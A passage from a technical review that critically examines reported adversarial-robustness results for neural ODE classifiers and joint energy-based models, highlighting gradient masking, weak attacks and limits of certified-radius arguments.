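| DOPRI5, tolerance 0.01 | 93.98 | 64.66 | 46.40 | 87.46 | 37.20 | 8.36 |
| DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32 | 63.87 | 46.20 | 87.54 | 36.19 | 7.75 |

With two other adaptive solvers, of second and third order, SOBlock's accuracy under 20-step PGD was between 57.7% and 67.1%. Every adaptive solver produced apparent robustness, but neither fixed-step solver did.

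The 0% scores show that neither the network's continuous form nor the stable design is enough to make a classifier robust at this radius. For the stable design, the RK4 result is stronger evidence than the Euler result. If a vector rotates at one radian per unit of time, an Euler step of length 1 makes it 41% longer, which destroys the property the design relies on. RK4 changes the length by only 0.6%, at least for rotations at that speed, and SOBlock still scored 0% with it.

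Changing the solver also changed the trained weights, so the comparison doesn't show that the solver alone made the difference. Training with DOPRI5 might produce a model that is harder to attack for some other reason. A cleaner test would keep one set of weights, replace DOPRI5 with many short fixed steps, and repeat the attack. Carrara and colleagues kept the weights fixed and found that the tolerance alone changes PGD's success rate, but they compared only adaptive solvers.

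It is also uncertain how the solver would hide the gradient. The output depends on the image partly through the step lengths, and code that treats these as constants when computing the gradient misses that effect. The output can also jump slightly when the solver switches from accepting a step to rejecting it. Some implementations compute the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time, which adds numerical error.

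Huang and colleagues argue that a loose tolerance makes the solver's step lengths vary more during an attack, which disturbs the gradient. Over 1,000 PGD iterations, the plain neural ODE's first step shrank from 0.262 to 0.244 at a tolerance of 0.1, but only from 0.097 to 0.094 at 0.001. The later steps don't fit this pattern. At a tolerance of 0.01, the end of the second step moved from 0.827 to 0.789, more than any change at 0.1.

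The accuracies also fit the argument poorly. Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold should remove most of the numerical error and with it most of the masking, but it lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD by only about 7 points for SOBlock and 6.5 for the plain neural ODE.

The Carlini–Wagner attack follows gradients through the same adaptive solver and fools SOBlock on every image, so those gradients must still contain enough information for an attack to succeed. PGD may have failed because its cross-entropy loss gave tiny gradients on a very confident model, or because its fixed-size sign steps worked poorly with noisy gradients. Running PGD with the margin loss would help distinguish these two explanations.

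The evidence that the PGD scores were misleading is therefore stronger than the evidence for the mechanism, so the word "Might" in the paper's title is appropriate. For the plain neural ODE, the main warning sign is that its accuracy fell from 42.69% to 13.14% when PGD took more steps. The published Carlini–Wagner and SPSA scores are for SONet and SOBlock.

### Tolerance as a defence

Carrara's group later used the tolerance as a defence. In *Defending Neural ODE Image Classifiers from Adversarial Attacks with Tolerance Randomization*, Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues (2021) first ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the residual and ODE-only networks, with the attacker and the model using the same tolerance. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on every image at every tolerance from 0.0001 to 1. The average perturbation it needed grew from $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $13.7 \times 10^{-5}$.

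The paper calls these figures $\ell_2$ norms, but they are far too small to be norms and are more likely mean squared changes. If so, the typical change to a colour value grew from about 1.2 to 3.0 levels. A loose tolerance then makes the attack harder, but the changes are still small.

On MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 69.7% as the solver tolerance rose from 0.0001 to 1. The attack was limited only in its number of iterations, not in perturbation size, so the 30% of failures at the highest tolerance reflect a failed search rather than an absence of adversarial examples.

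Carrara and colleagues then computed attacks at the training tolerance of 0.001 and classified the attacked images at other tolerances. At 0.1, the CIFAR-10 model classified about 60% of them correctly. But the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so its images usually lie just across the decision boundary, and almost any small change to the model can reverse the misclassification. The attack has a setting that requires a more confident wrong answer, which would make the misclassification harder to reverse.

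Carrara and colleagues' detector classifies each image up to 20 times, each time with a solver tolerance drawn at random between 0.00001 and 0.1, and rejects the image if too few of the predictions agree. When all 20 had to agree, it kept 92.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images and let through 15% of attacked ones. The attacker didn't know about the detector, and the researchers left attacks designed against it to future work.

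Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues (2022) returned to the question in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*, where they also consider an attacker who knows about the defence and can change the tolerance used to compute the attack. This is an adaptive evaluation, but the designers of the defence ran it themselves, and an attacker can do more than change the tolerance. For example, the attacker could average the loss over several tolerances at every step and require a confident wrong answer at all of them.

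Such an attack would probably work, because the solver approximates the same differential equation, with the same weights, at every tolerance. A perturbation that moves the exact solution well past the decision boundary should fool the model at most tolerances, and the 20 predictions would then agree on the wrong class. With 20 tolerances per step, the attack would take roughly 20 times as much computation, which is feasible for networks of this size.

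Carrara and Falchi (2022) applied the same idea to detecting altered photographs in *Tuning neural ODE networks to increase adversarial robustness in image forensics*. Other researchers have changed the equation instead of the solver. For example, *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) alters the weights only as much as needed for the neural ODE to meet a chosen stability bound.

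## Neural ODEs built to be stable

SONet's equation was meant to keep a perturbation at its original size. Other researchers have tried to build neural ODEs that shrink perturbations, or at least explicitly limit how much they grow. These networks did well in their designers' tests. But an independent group retested SODEF, one of the best known, and found it no more robust than the convolutional network inside it.

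### How fast a perturbation can grow

Let $z_1(t)$ and $z_2(t)$ be the hidden states for a clean image and its attacked version, and let $r(t)$ be the distance between them. Differentiating the squared distance gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,r^2 = 2\,(z_1 - z_2)^\top\big(f(z_1) - f(z_2)\big).$$

If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, the right-hand side is at most $2Lr^2$, which gives the Grönwall bound that Yan and colleagues cite, $r(T) \le e^{LT}\,r(0)$.

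This bound assumes that the two states always move directly apart. Suppose instead that they always move towards each other fast enough that

$$(z_1 - z_2)^\top\big(f(z_1) - f(z_2)\big) \le -c\,r^2$$

for some positive $c$. The same calculation then gives $r(T) \le e^{-cT}\,r(0)$, and the dynamics are said to contract at rate $c$. At $T = 1$, a Lipschitz constant of 2 allows a perturbation to grow by a factor of up to 7.4, while contraction at rate 1 shrinks it to at most 0.37 of its size. A distance of 0.1 becomes at most 0.74 in the first case and at most 0.037 in the second.

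Both bounds can apply to the same equation. For example, $dz/dt = -2z$ has Lipschitz constant 2 but contracts at rate 2, so the true factor at $T = 1$ is 0.14.

The test for contraction uses the Jacobian $J$ of $f$, the matrix of its derivatives. The largest eigenvalue of $(J + J^\top)/2$ is called the logarithmic norm of $J$. If it is at most $\delta$ at every state, perturbations grow by a factor of at most $e^{\delta T}$, so a negative $\delta$ means contraction.

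Stability in the usual sense is a weaker property, because it concerns the eigenvalues of $J$ itself and what happens after a long time. Consider the equations

$$\frac{dz_1}{dt} = -z_1 + 10z_2, \qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt} = -z_2,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are now the two coordinates of one state. Both eigenvalues are −1, so every perturbation eventually dies out. But a perturbation of length 1 in the second coordinate has length 3.7 at $t = 1$, and a classifier that reads the state at that moment receives the enlarged version. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, give this as their reason for preferring contraction to asymptotic stability.

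### Why a stable equation can still give a fragile classifier

A classifier has to send inputs from different classes to different final states, so its ODE often has several stable equilibria, which are states where the motion stops and to which nearby states return. Each equilibrium has a basin, the set of starting points that end up there. A perturbation dies out if it keeps the starting point in the same basin, but grows if it moves the starting point into another.

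The equation $dz/dt = z - z^3$ has stable equilibria at 1 and −1, and the boundary between their basins is at 0. An image whose features start at 0.1 reaches 0.998 at $T = 5$. If an attacker moves the starting point to −0.05, the state reaches −0.991. The stable dynamics increase the difference from 0.15 to almost 2 and make the classifier more confident in its mistake.

Contraction everywhere would rule this out, but it would also pull the classes together. If every distance shrinks to 37% of its original value, a final layer with weights 2.7 times as large restores both the separation between classes and the original sensitivity. A bound on the ODE block therefore does little to limit the network's sensitivity unless the final layer is bounded too.

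The layers before the ODE matter just as much. Write $K_{\text{in}}$ and $K_{\text{out}}$ for the Lipschitz constants of the layers before and after it. The whole classifier can then enlarge a perturbation by up to

$$K_{\text{out}}\; e^{\delta T}\, K_{\text{in}}.$$

The equation does not limit $K_{\text{in}}$. If the first layers enlarge a perturbation 50 times and the ODE shrinks it to 37% of that size, the final layer still receives a change about 18 times as large as the attacker's.

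*Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* includes a baseline whose equation, $dx/dt = -A^\top\sigma(Ax + b)$, cannot enlarge a perturbation, whatever the weights. The classifier put three convolutional layers before the ODE block and reached 75.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. A one-step attack with a radius of only 0.006, about 1.5 colour levels, reduced accuracy to 41.0%. If the numerical solution behaves like the exact one, the ODE block didn't amplify the attack, so the sensitivity must come from the other layers.

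### How SODEF works

*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) starts from a flaw in TisODE. TisODE penalises movement late in the trajectory, but an equation with $f = 0$ everywhere incurs no penalty even though it passes every perturbation through unchanged.

Their own network, SODEF, has a convolutional feature extractor, an ODE and a final linear layer. It is trained to place the features of each clean image close to a Lyapunov-stable equilibrium, so that the ODE pulls slightly perturbed features back to the same point. This requires $f$ to be near zero at the features and the eigenvalues of its Jacobian to have negative real parts.

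Computing the eigenvalues of a large matrix at every training step would be slow, so Kang and colleagues use a sufficient condition on the matrix entries alone. If every diagonal entry is negative, and its absolute value is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, then every eigenvalue has a negative real part. SODEF adds three penalties to the classification loss: one on the size of $f$, one that pushes the diagonal entries below zero, and one that pushes their absolute values above the sums for the rest of their rows.

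To keep the classes apart, Kang and colleagues fix the final layer's weights in advance, with one vector per class, and spread the vectors as widely as possible. With ten classes, each pair is about 96 degrees apart.

The theory gives less protection than this design suggests, and it doesn't guarantee a robustness radius for any individual image. Kang and colleagues prove that if the features fill some region continuously, they can't all be stable equilibria. If every point in the region were an equilibrium, $f$ and its derivatives would be zero there, so nothing would pull a perturbed state back. They show instead that an equation with finitely many stable equilibria can satisfy the conditions on average. The training penalties also sum over all rows of the Jacobian, so a strongly dominant row can offset one that violates the condition.

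### SODEF's reported scores

SODEF can be added to a network that is already robust. Kang and colleagues took a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, removed its last layer, froze the rest and added their ODE with $T = 5$. The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255.

| Attack | TRADES alone | TRADES with SODEF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48 | 85.18 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08 | 70.90 |
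| APGD, targeted DLR | 53.70 | 64.15 |
| FAB | 54.18 | 82.92 |
| Square | 59.12 | 62.21 |
| AutoAttack, all four | 53.69 | 57.76 |

The 4-point gain under AutoAttack looks less solid when the separate attacks are compared. The gradient-free Square attack is the weakest of the four on the TRADES network, as it should be, but the strongest with SODEF, where FAB hardly works. Both results with SODEF are typical signs of masked gradients. Kang and colleagues solved the ODE with a fifth-order Runge–Kutta method, so if its steps were adaptive, the solver may have contributed to the masking.

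Kang and colleagues also tested SODEF without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, SODEF kept 55.59% accuracy under PGD, while a plain neural ODE, TisODE and a network without an ODE all fell below 4%. But when they computed the attack on an ordinary ResNet-18 and transferred it, SODEF's accuracy fell to 34%. They acknowledge that masked gradients may explain why the transfer attack did more damage than the white-box one.

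SODEF's most striking score is on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With an EfficientNet (a CNN) as the feature extractor and no adversarial training, SODEF kept 79.10% accuracy under AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 and $T = 10$. The adversarially trained TRADES network kept only 59.42% at the same radius on CIFAR-10, which has only 10 classes.

The result depends abruptly on the integration time:

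| $T$ | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.15 | 4.87 |
| 6 | 88.00 | 4.33 |
| 7 | 87.92 | 30.66 |
| 8 | 88.00 | 78.80 |
| 10 | 88.10 | 79.10 |

Real contraction would reduce the effect of a perturbation steadily as $T$ increases. A jump from 4% to 79% between $T = 6$ and $T = 8$ is easier to explain if the gradients stop being useful. The equation shrinks the gradient along with the perturbation. APGD rescales the gradient, but this doesn't help once the numerical error is larger than the remaining gradient.

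Square could not expose such a failure here because it barely worked even on the undefended EfficientNet, which kept 84.52% accuracy under Square but 0.00% under the full AutoAttack. So once the gradient attacks failed on SODEF, AutoAttack had no other effective attack.

### The independent retest

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested the TRADES version of SODEF in a study of nine defences that do extra computation on each test image. AutoAttack isn't designed for such defences, and RobustBench excludes models that run an optimisation during inference.

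Kang and colleagues had already included a transfer attack in this evaluation, running AutoAttack on the TRADES network and classifying the resulting images with SODEF. Croce and colleagues found two weaknesses in that test. AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example, and the TRADES network resists most attacks, so most of the transferred images were clean. AutoAttack also stops once the label changes, without looking for a more confident mistake that would be more likely to persist after the ODE.

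They replaced it with 100 steps of APGD on the TRADES network. The attack kept raising the loss for every image, even after the TRADES network changed its prediction. They ran it with three losses and counted an image as robust only if SODEF classified all the resulting versions correctly. The table gives percentage accuracies on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Radius | TRADES, AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred APGD |
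|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 53.9 | 60.9 | 52.2 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 59.1 | 66.8 | 58.2 |

SODEF's advantage disappears at both radii. It scores slightly below the TRADES network, but with 1,000 images the standard error is about 1.6 points, so this is weak evidence that the ODE lowers the scores. SODEF also takes about twice as long to classify an image.

Croce and colleagues designed this attack for SODEF, and it exploits the attacker's access to the feature extractor. It never uses the gradient of the ODE, so an attack that does might reduce accuracy further. The result also fits the argument about basins. If an attack pushes the features deep into the region of a wrong class, the ODE starts from there, and its stability would not bring them back.

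They didn't retest the CIFAR-100 model, so they neither confirmed nor refuted its 79.10% figure. But the warning signs in Kang and colleagues' own results are strong enough to disregard that figure as evidence of robustness.

### Limiting growth during training

Later methods control how fast perturbations grow instead of fixing equilibria. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) does this by changing the matrix $A$ in the equation $dx/dt = \sigma(Ax + b)$. It trains the network normally, then looks for the matrix closest to $A$ whose logarithmic norm is at most a chosen $\delta$ when the matrix is multiplied by any slopes the activation function can take. It then keeps the new matrix fixed and retrains the other layers.

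For a given size of change to $A$, the search's inner loop finds the change that lowers the logarithmic norm most. An outer loop then adjusts the size until the norm just reaches $\delta$. For the 64 × 64 matrices in the experiments, the search takes a few seconds. The method usually allows a moderate positive $\delta$, because a contracting equation can be less accurate.

The networks are small. On CIFAR-10, stabilisation raised accuracy from 32.1% to 47.3% under the fast gradient sign method at a radius of 0.006. On SVHN, it raised accuracy from 28.2% to 53.3% at a radius of 0.012, or about three colour levels. Both radii are a fraction of the usual 8/255. Both attacks also take only one step, so an iterative attack could do considerably more damage.

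Two choices make the gains hard to interpret. Cross-validation selected the best $\delta$ separately for each attack radius, so the clean and robust scores in a row may come from different networks, but a defender has to choose one. The stabilised networks also have a final layer of norm 1, unlike the plain ones, so some of the improvement may come from that constraint rather than from the modified equation.

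Zakwan and colleagues instead add a penalty during training. In the simplest version of their condition, each unit's weight on itself must be negative and outweigh its connections to and from all other units. In a convolutional layer, the self-weight is the central value of the filter that connects a channel to itself, so they can compute the penalty from the filters without building the full weight matrix.

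The condition is strict when activation slopes lie between 0.1 and 1. With the target contraction rate $\rho$ set to 2, as in the paper, each self-weight must exceed 10 plus five times the sum of the other connections. Even so, a perturbation is guaranteed to shrink by only 10%, because the condition as printed ensures contraction at rate $\rho/2$ and the equation runs only until $T = 0.1$.

On MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy under PGD from 36% to 66% at a radius of 0.03, with no loss of clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing), accuracy rose from 11% to 26%. These figures are averages over ten training runs, and the gains are much larger than the variation between runs. A 10% reduction in the perturbation seems too small to explain them. The penalty may help mainly by keeping the perturbation from growing, or it may shrink the perturbation by more than the guaranteed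 amount.

This evaluation shows fewer signs of gradient masking than most. The network uses ten fixed Euler steps, so adaptive steps can't disturb the gradient. Zakwan and colleagues also transferred attacks from an unregularised neural ODE. At a radius of 0.03, accuracy was 89.3% under these attacks and 64.9% under the white-box attack. A white-box attack should reduce accuracy more than a transferred one, as it did here, but this doesn't prove that PGD found the worst perturbations. The radius is also very small for MNIST, a tenth of the 0.3 at which Yan and colleagues tested TisODE.

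Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, penalise the growth at particular inputs instead of a bound over all states. The largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent at an input $x_0$ is

$$\lambda_{\max}(T, x_0) = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\left\|\frac{\partial z(T)}{\partial x_0}\right\|_2.$$

A tiny perturbation in the most sensitive direction grows by a factor of $e^{\lambda_{\max} T}$. With $\lambda_{\max} = 0.3$ and $T = 10$, the value of $T$ they use, the factor is about 20.

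They trained networks on two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. The exponents were largest along the boundary between the classes, where the equation has to pull neighbouring points apart. When they penalised large exponents over the whole time interval, the exponents fell almost everywhere, but the predictions hardly changed because the final layer did compensate in practice.

Penalising only the first fifth of the interval had more effect and required less computation. It widened the strip where the classifier is unsure, which could make attacks easier to detect. But lower confidence on both sides of the boundary doesn't move the boundary, and robust accuracy depends on its position. The experiment is a demonstration on two-dimensional data, so it doesn't estimate robustness on images.

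### Matching basins to classes

Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, argue that earlier methods impose stability in the wrong places. SODEF tries to make every clean image an equilibrium, although it would be enough for an attacked image to stay in the basin of its class. Other methods make all states converge towards one point, which brings the classes together.

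Zubov-Net learns a function $W_i$ for each class $i$. The function is 0 at the equilibrium of that class and rises towards 1 further away, and the predicted class is the one with the lowest value. Training penalises the network when $W_i$ doesn't fall along the trajectories at the rate Zubov's theorem requires for a true basin of attraction. Another penalty pushes the regions of different classes apart. The aim is to make the equation's basins match the classifier's decision regions.

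Luo and colleagues tested Zubov-Net with five white-box attacks that had access to the whole network. On SVHN, accuracy averaged over the attacks and two perturbation radii was 74.3% for Zubov-Net, 67.4% for SODEF, 66.1% for a plain neural ODE and 65.6% for an undefended ResNet-18.

The last figure shows that the attacks weren't working properly. An ordinary ResNet-18 should have almost no accuracy left at 8/255, but its accuracy on SVHN was still 69.87% under ten-step PGD, and doubling the radius to 16/255 only lowered this to 69.56%. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 52.48% under PGD but 39.66% under the one-step attack, which should be weaker.

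Another attack, Jitter, reduced the same CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 18.30% at 8/255 and 6.90% at 16/255, so adversarial examples existed that PGD had missed. Zubov-Net beat the plain neural ODE under Jitter on SVHN, with 67.4% accuracy against 59.2% at 8/255. But an attack that leaves an undefended network with 58% accuracy can't establish how robust the other networks are. Luo and colleagues also include attacks they describe as adaptive, but the averages above come from the standard attacks.

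The table compares the main image results in this section. For SODEF, the baseline is the TRADES network, and for the other methods it is a plain neural ODE. Scores are percentage accuracies under attack, and all radii are $\ell_\infty$.

| Method | Dataset | Attack | Radius | Baseline | With method | Adaptive attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF, original test | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 53.69 | 57.76 | No |
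| SODEF, retest | CIFAR-10 | APGD transferred from TRADES | 8/255 | 53.9 | 52.2 | Yes, without gradients through the ODE |
| Minimal weight perturbation | CIFAR-10 | One-step | 0.006 | 32.1 | 47.3 | No |
| Minimal weight perturbation | SVHN | One-step | 0.012 | 28.2 | 53.3 | No |
| Contraction penalty | MNIST | PGD | 0.03 | 36 | 66 | No |
| Contraction penalty | Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 0.03 | 11 | 26 | No |
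| Zubov-Net | SVHN | PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 70.48 | 72.83 | No |
| Zubov-Net | SVHN | Jitter, 10 steps | 8/255 | 59.17 | 67.38 | No |

The gains from the contraction penalty and the edited weights may be real at these small radii, but they are gains over other neural ODEs and don't show an advantage over CNNs. A neural ODE solved with fixed Euler steps is a residual network, and one could limit the growth of perturbations in an ordinary residual network in much the same way.

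### From growth bounds to certificates

A growth bound can in principle prove that no attack within some radius succeeds. Suppose the network from image to logits has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$, and the correct logit exceeds every other by at least $m$. A perturbation of $\ell_2$ size $r$ changes the logits by at most $Kr$, and the difference between two of them by at most $\sqrt{2}\,Kr$. The prediction is therefore safe within

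$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,K}.$$

For the stabilised CIFAR-10 networks with edited weights, $K$ is at most $e^{\delta}$ times the norms of the three convolutional layers. If $K$ were 10 and the margin 2, the certified radius would be 0.14. An $\ell_\infty$ attack at 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1.74 in $\ell_2$ distance, and certifying a radius that large with the same $K$ would require a margin of about 25. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* tabulates accuracies under attack, not certified radii.

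Forward invariance uses the geometry of the equation instead of a single worst-case factor. A region is forward invariant if no trajectory that starts inside it can leave, which holds when the equation's vector field points inwards everywhere on the boundary. FI-ODE takes this approach. Luo and colleagues describe it as imposing stability conditions on regions defined by Lyapunov functions chosen in advance.

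If the classifier assigns every state in such a region to the correct class, certifying an input only requires showing that no allowed perturbation can push its starting state out of the region. This again requires a bound on the layers before the ODE. The inward condition must also hold at every point of the boundary, so checking sampled points during training does not prove it.

Luo and colleagues derive a certified radius for Zubov-Net in a similar way:

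$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{1 - W_y(h_x(0))}{L_\phi L_W},$$

where $h_x(0)$ is the state at which the ODE starts, $y$ is the correct class, and $L_\phi$ and $L_W$ are the Lipschitz constants of the feature extractor and of $W_y$. With $W_y = 0.2$, $L_\phi = 50$ and $L_W = 2$, the radius is 0.008. The extractor is a ResNet-18 with no stated limit on $L_\phi$, so the actual radius could be much smaller.

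The formula also assumes that the mismatch between $W_i$ and the true basins is exactly zero for every class, and the network seems unable to meet this condition. The network computes $W_i = 1 - \exp(-V_i)$ from a finite $V_i$, so $W_i$ is below 1 at every state. The region $W_i < 1$, which is supposed to be the basin of class $i$, is therefore the whole space for every class, but the theory requires that the basins not overlap. Training can reduce the mismatch at sampled points, but the formula gives no guarantee when the match is only approximate.

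## Classifiers trained as energy-based models

A convolutional classifier trained as a joint energy-based model (JEM) learns how likely an image is as well as how to label it. Grathwohl and colleagues reported that this made the classifier considerably more robust without adversarial training. But a later study measured only about 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Methods that add adversarial training to a JEM score much higher, but the energy terms seem to contribute little to that gain.

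### The energy in the logits

Let $z_i(x)$ be a classifier's logit for class $i$ on image $x$. Grathwohl and colleagues use these logits to define a joint density over images and labels:

$$p(x, y) = \frac{\exp(z_y(x))}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the same for all images and labels. Summing over the labels gives the density of the image alone, and with it the energy:

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_i \exp(z_i(x))}{Z}, \qquad E(x) = -\log \sum_i \exp(z_i(x)).$$

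Dividing $p(x, y)$ by $p(x)$ cancels $Z$ and gives back the ordinary softmax. More generally, Dai and Du (2026) emphasise in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that one energy function can define both a joint and a conditional distribution, which differ only in their normalising constants.

Suppose an image has logits 2, 1 and 0. The class probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the energy is $-\log(e^2 + e + 1) \approx -2.41$. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy to −7.41, so the model assigns the image a likelihood $e^5 \approx 148$ times as high.

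The cross-entropy loss used in ordinary training depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of an image's logits does not change it. JEM training uses this freedom to make the energy low for real images and higher elsewhere.

### One training step

The training objective is $\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$. The first term is the usual classification objective. The gradient of the second with respect to the weights $\theta$ is

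$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\left[\frac{\partial E(x')}{\partial \theta}\right] - \frac{\partial E(x)}{\partial \theta}.$$

Following this gradient lowers the energy of the real image $x$ and raises the energy of images $x'$ that are likely under the model. If the model's distribution matches that of the real images, the two effects cancel on average.

Nobody can draw exact samples from $p$, so JEM approximates them with Langevin dynamics. One step on CIFAR-10, with colour values between −1 and 1, goes as follows:

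1. Compute the cross-entropy on a batch of real images.
2. Take starting images from a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples, replacing each with random noise 5% of the time.
3. Update each starting image 20 times with $x' \leftarrow x' - \nabla E(x') + 0.01\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is standard normal noise.
4. Add $E(x) - E(x')$ to the cross-entropy, treat $x'$ as fixed, and update the weights to lower the total.
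5. Put $x'$ back in the buffer.

A Langevin step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so the whole procedure takes roughly 21 times as much as training a classifier. Without the buffer, Grathwohl and colleagues needed at least 80 Langevin steps for stable training.

The samples are approximate. With this step size, correct Langevin dynamics would add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which would overwhelm an image whose colour values span 2. JEM adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sampling is close to plain gradient descent on the energy.

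The resulting classifier is nearly as accurate as an ordinary one, reaching 92.9% on CIFAR-10 compared with 93.6% for the same network trained only to classify. Neither network used batch normalisation, and adding it raised the ordinary network's accuracy to 95.8%. Accuracy depends heavily on how the objective is split. It fell to 30.1% when Grathwohl and colleagues trained on $\log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y)$ instead.

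### Why training diverges

Training works only while real and sampled images have similar energies. The term $E(x) - E(x')$ has no lower limit, so if the sampler fails to find low-energy images, the network can keep reducing its loss by raising the energy of bad samples.

Grathwohl and colleagues found that the buffer occasionally supplies an image with unusually high energy. The gradient from such an image can be orders of magnitude larger than the others, so a single update can ruin the network. They tried clipping the gradients, clipping the energies and ignoring these images, but found no version that stabilised training without hurting the results. They mostly restarted from a saved checkpoint with a different random seed. Late in training, they doubled the number of Langevin steps to 40.

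In *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, Knopov (2026) used 40 steps from the start. All four runs, including two with a modified sampler, still diverged between epochs 115 and 132. In the two runs with a complete log, the average energy of the sampled images jumped from about −0.3 to 37 or 38, while that of the real images rose only to 1 or less. The largest gradient norm, typically about 13, exceeded 70,000. This pattern is consistent with a bad sample in the buffer causing the divergence, though Knopov didn't keep the records needed to identify it.

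A published JEM may therefore come from a run that someone restarted by hand several times. Those restarts alone could make two networks trained with the same recipe differ in robustness.

### How robust plain JEM is

Grathwohl and colleagues attacked 300 CIFAR-10 images with PGD, using 40 steps and 20 random restarts under both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ limits. They also ran two gradient-free attacks, the Boundary attack and a pointwise attack. They tested JEM as an ordinary classifier and with one or ten Langevin steps before classification.

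The JEM paper plots accuracy against perturbation radius instead of listing the values. Used as an ordinary classifier, JEM was noticeably more accurate than a network with standard training, and the extra Langevin steps improved its accuracy further. At many radii, JEM was less accurate than adversarially trained networks.

An earlier energy-based model by Du and Mordatch (2019) had only 49.1% clean accuracy, but it overtook ten-step JEM beyond an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 12 and an adversarially trained network beyond 18, apparently measured in colour levels. Under $\ell_2$ attacks it overtook the adversarially trained network at 280 and JEM only at 525, so JEM also beat that network between those radii. Networks trained for smaller radii usually have little accuracy left at radii this large.

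With 300 images, the standard error of an accuracy can be almost 3 percentage points. The gradient-free attacks were weaker than PGD, which Grathwohl and colleagues take as evidence against gradient masking in JEM. But the Boundary attack can greatly overestimate the smallest change needed to cause a misclassification, as it did in Benz and colleagues' experiments, so it could be weaker than PGD even if PGD were far from optimal.

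Another test started from random noise and changed the image until the network was more than 90% confident that it showed a car. The standard network reached this confidence on images that still looked like unstructured noise, while JEM's images developed recognisable parts of cars. This suggests that JEM's features correspond better to real objects, but the test doesn't measure how easily an attacker can change the label of a photograph.

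Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, later tested plain JEM at 8/255. Its accuracy was 4.28% under AutoAttack and 7.28% under 20-step PGD, compared with 0% and 0.06% for a network with standard training. They don't mention Langevin steps at test time, so the scores are presumably for JEM as an ordinary classifier.

In that role JEM is a CNN whose weights come from energy training. It has no solver or sampler that would require an adaptive attack, and a stronger attack could only lower a score that is already close to zero. Energy training therefore adds a little robustness at this radius, but far less than adversarial training does.

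### JEM++ and SADA-JEM

Two later versions made the training more stable. *JEM++* (Yang and Ji, 2021) clips every entry of the energy gradient during sampling, so that no step can produce extreme colour values. It also starts new samples from Gaussian distributions fitted to the training images of each class instead of from uniform noise. These samples resemble real images enough for batch normalisation to work. It saves time by updating the images several times for each full pass through the network. With ten full passes per training step, JEM++ reached 93.5% accuracy, and an epoch took 20 minutes instead of 30.

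*Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (Yang, Su and Ji, 2022) introduces SADA-JEM, which adds sharpness-aware training, the method Shao and colleagues used to get their headline score for ViTs. SADA-JEM also computes the energy term on unaugmented images, because otherwise the model learns to generate cropped and padded images. Its clean accuracy is 96.0%, compared with 96.2% for a standard classifier.

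Both papers plot robustness under PGD as curves. Yang and Ji found JEM++ about as robust as JEM. Yang and colleagues claim in their abstract that SADA-JEM is more robust than JEM by a notable margin, but their results section describes the two as similar. They used BPDA and averaged gradients over random draws, a more careful attack than plain PGD.

The AutoAttack scores that Jiang and colleagues report don't fit these findings. JEM++ scored 41.06% and SADA-JEM 29.63%, seven to ten times JEM's score. The attacked networks may not be the ones in the original papers, and the number of sampling steps during training also affects robustness.

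A score of 41.06% would be remarkable for a network trained without adversarial examples, since the adversarially trained networks of the same size in that study score only 50% to 56%. SADA-JEM's accuracy falls 14 points, from 43.64% under PGD to 29.63% under AutoAttack, while none of the adversarially trained networks loses more than about 8 points. PGD is therefore less reliable on SADA-JEM than on those networks, and a stronger attack might lower SADA-JEM's score further.

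### Whether sampling flattens the energy

Yang and colleagues found that using more sampling steps during training makes SADA-JEM much less robust. They cite Zhu and colleagues (2021), who explain that raising the energy of the samples smooths the energy around real images as long as the samples are not too close to them. More steps bring the samples closer, so training lowers the energy at a real image and raises it right next to that image, which makes the energy steeper.

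The finding fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the number of steps also affects clean accuracy and image quality. The energy landscapes that Yang and colleagues plot don't establish it either, because they show how the energy changes when the weights change, whereas an attacker changes the image. JEM has the sharpest landscape in those plots, even though it is more robust than the standard classifier.

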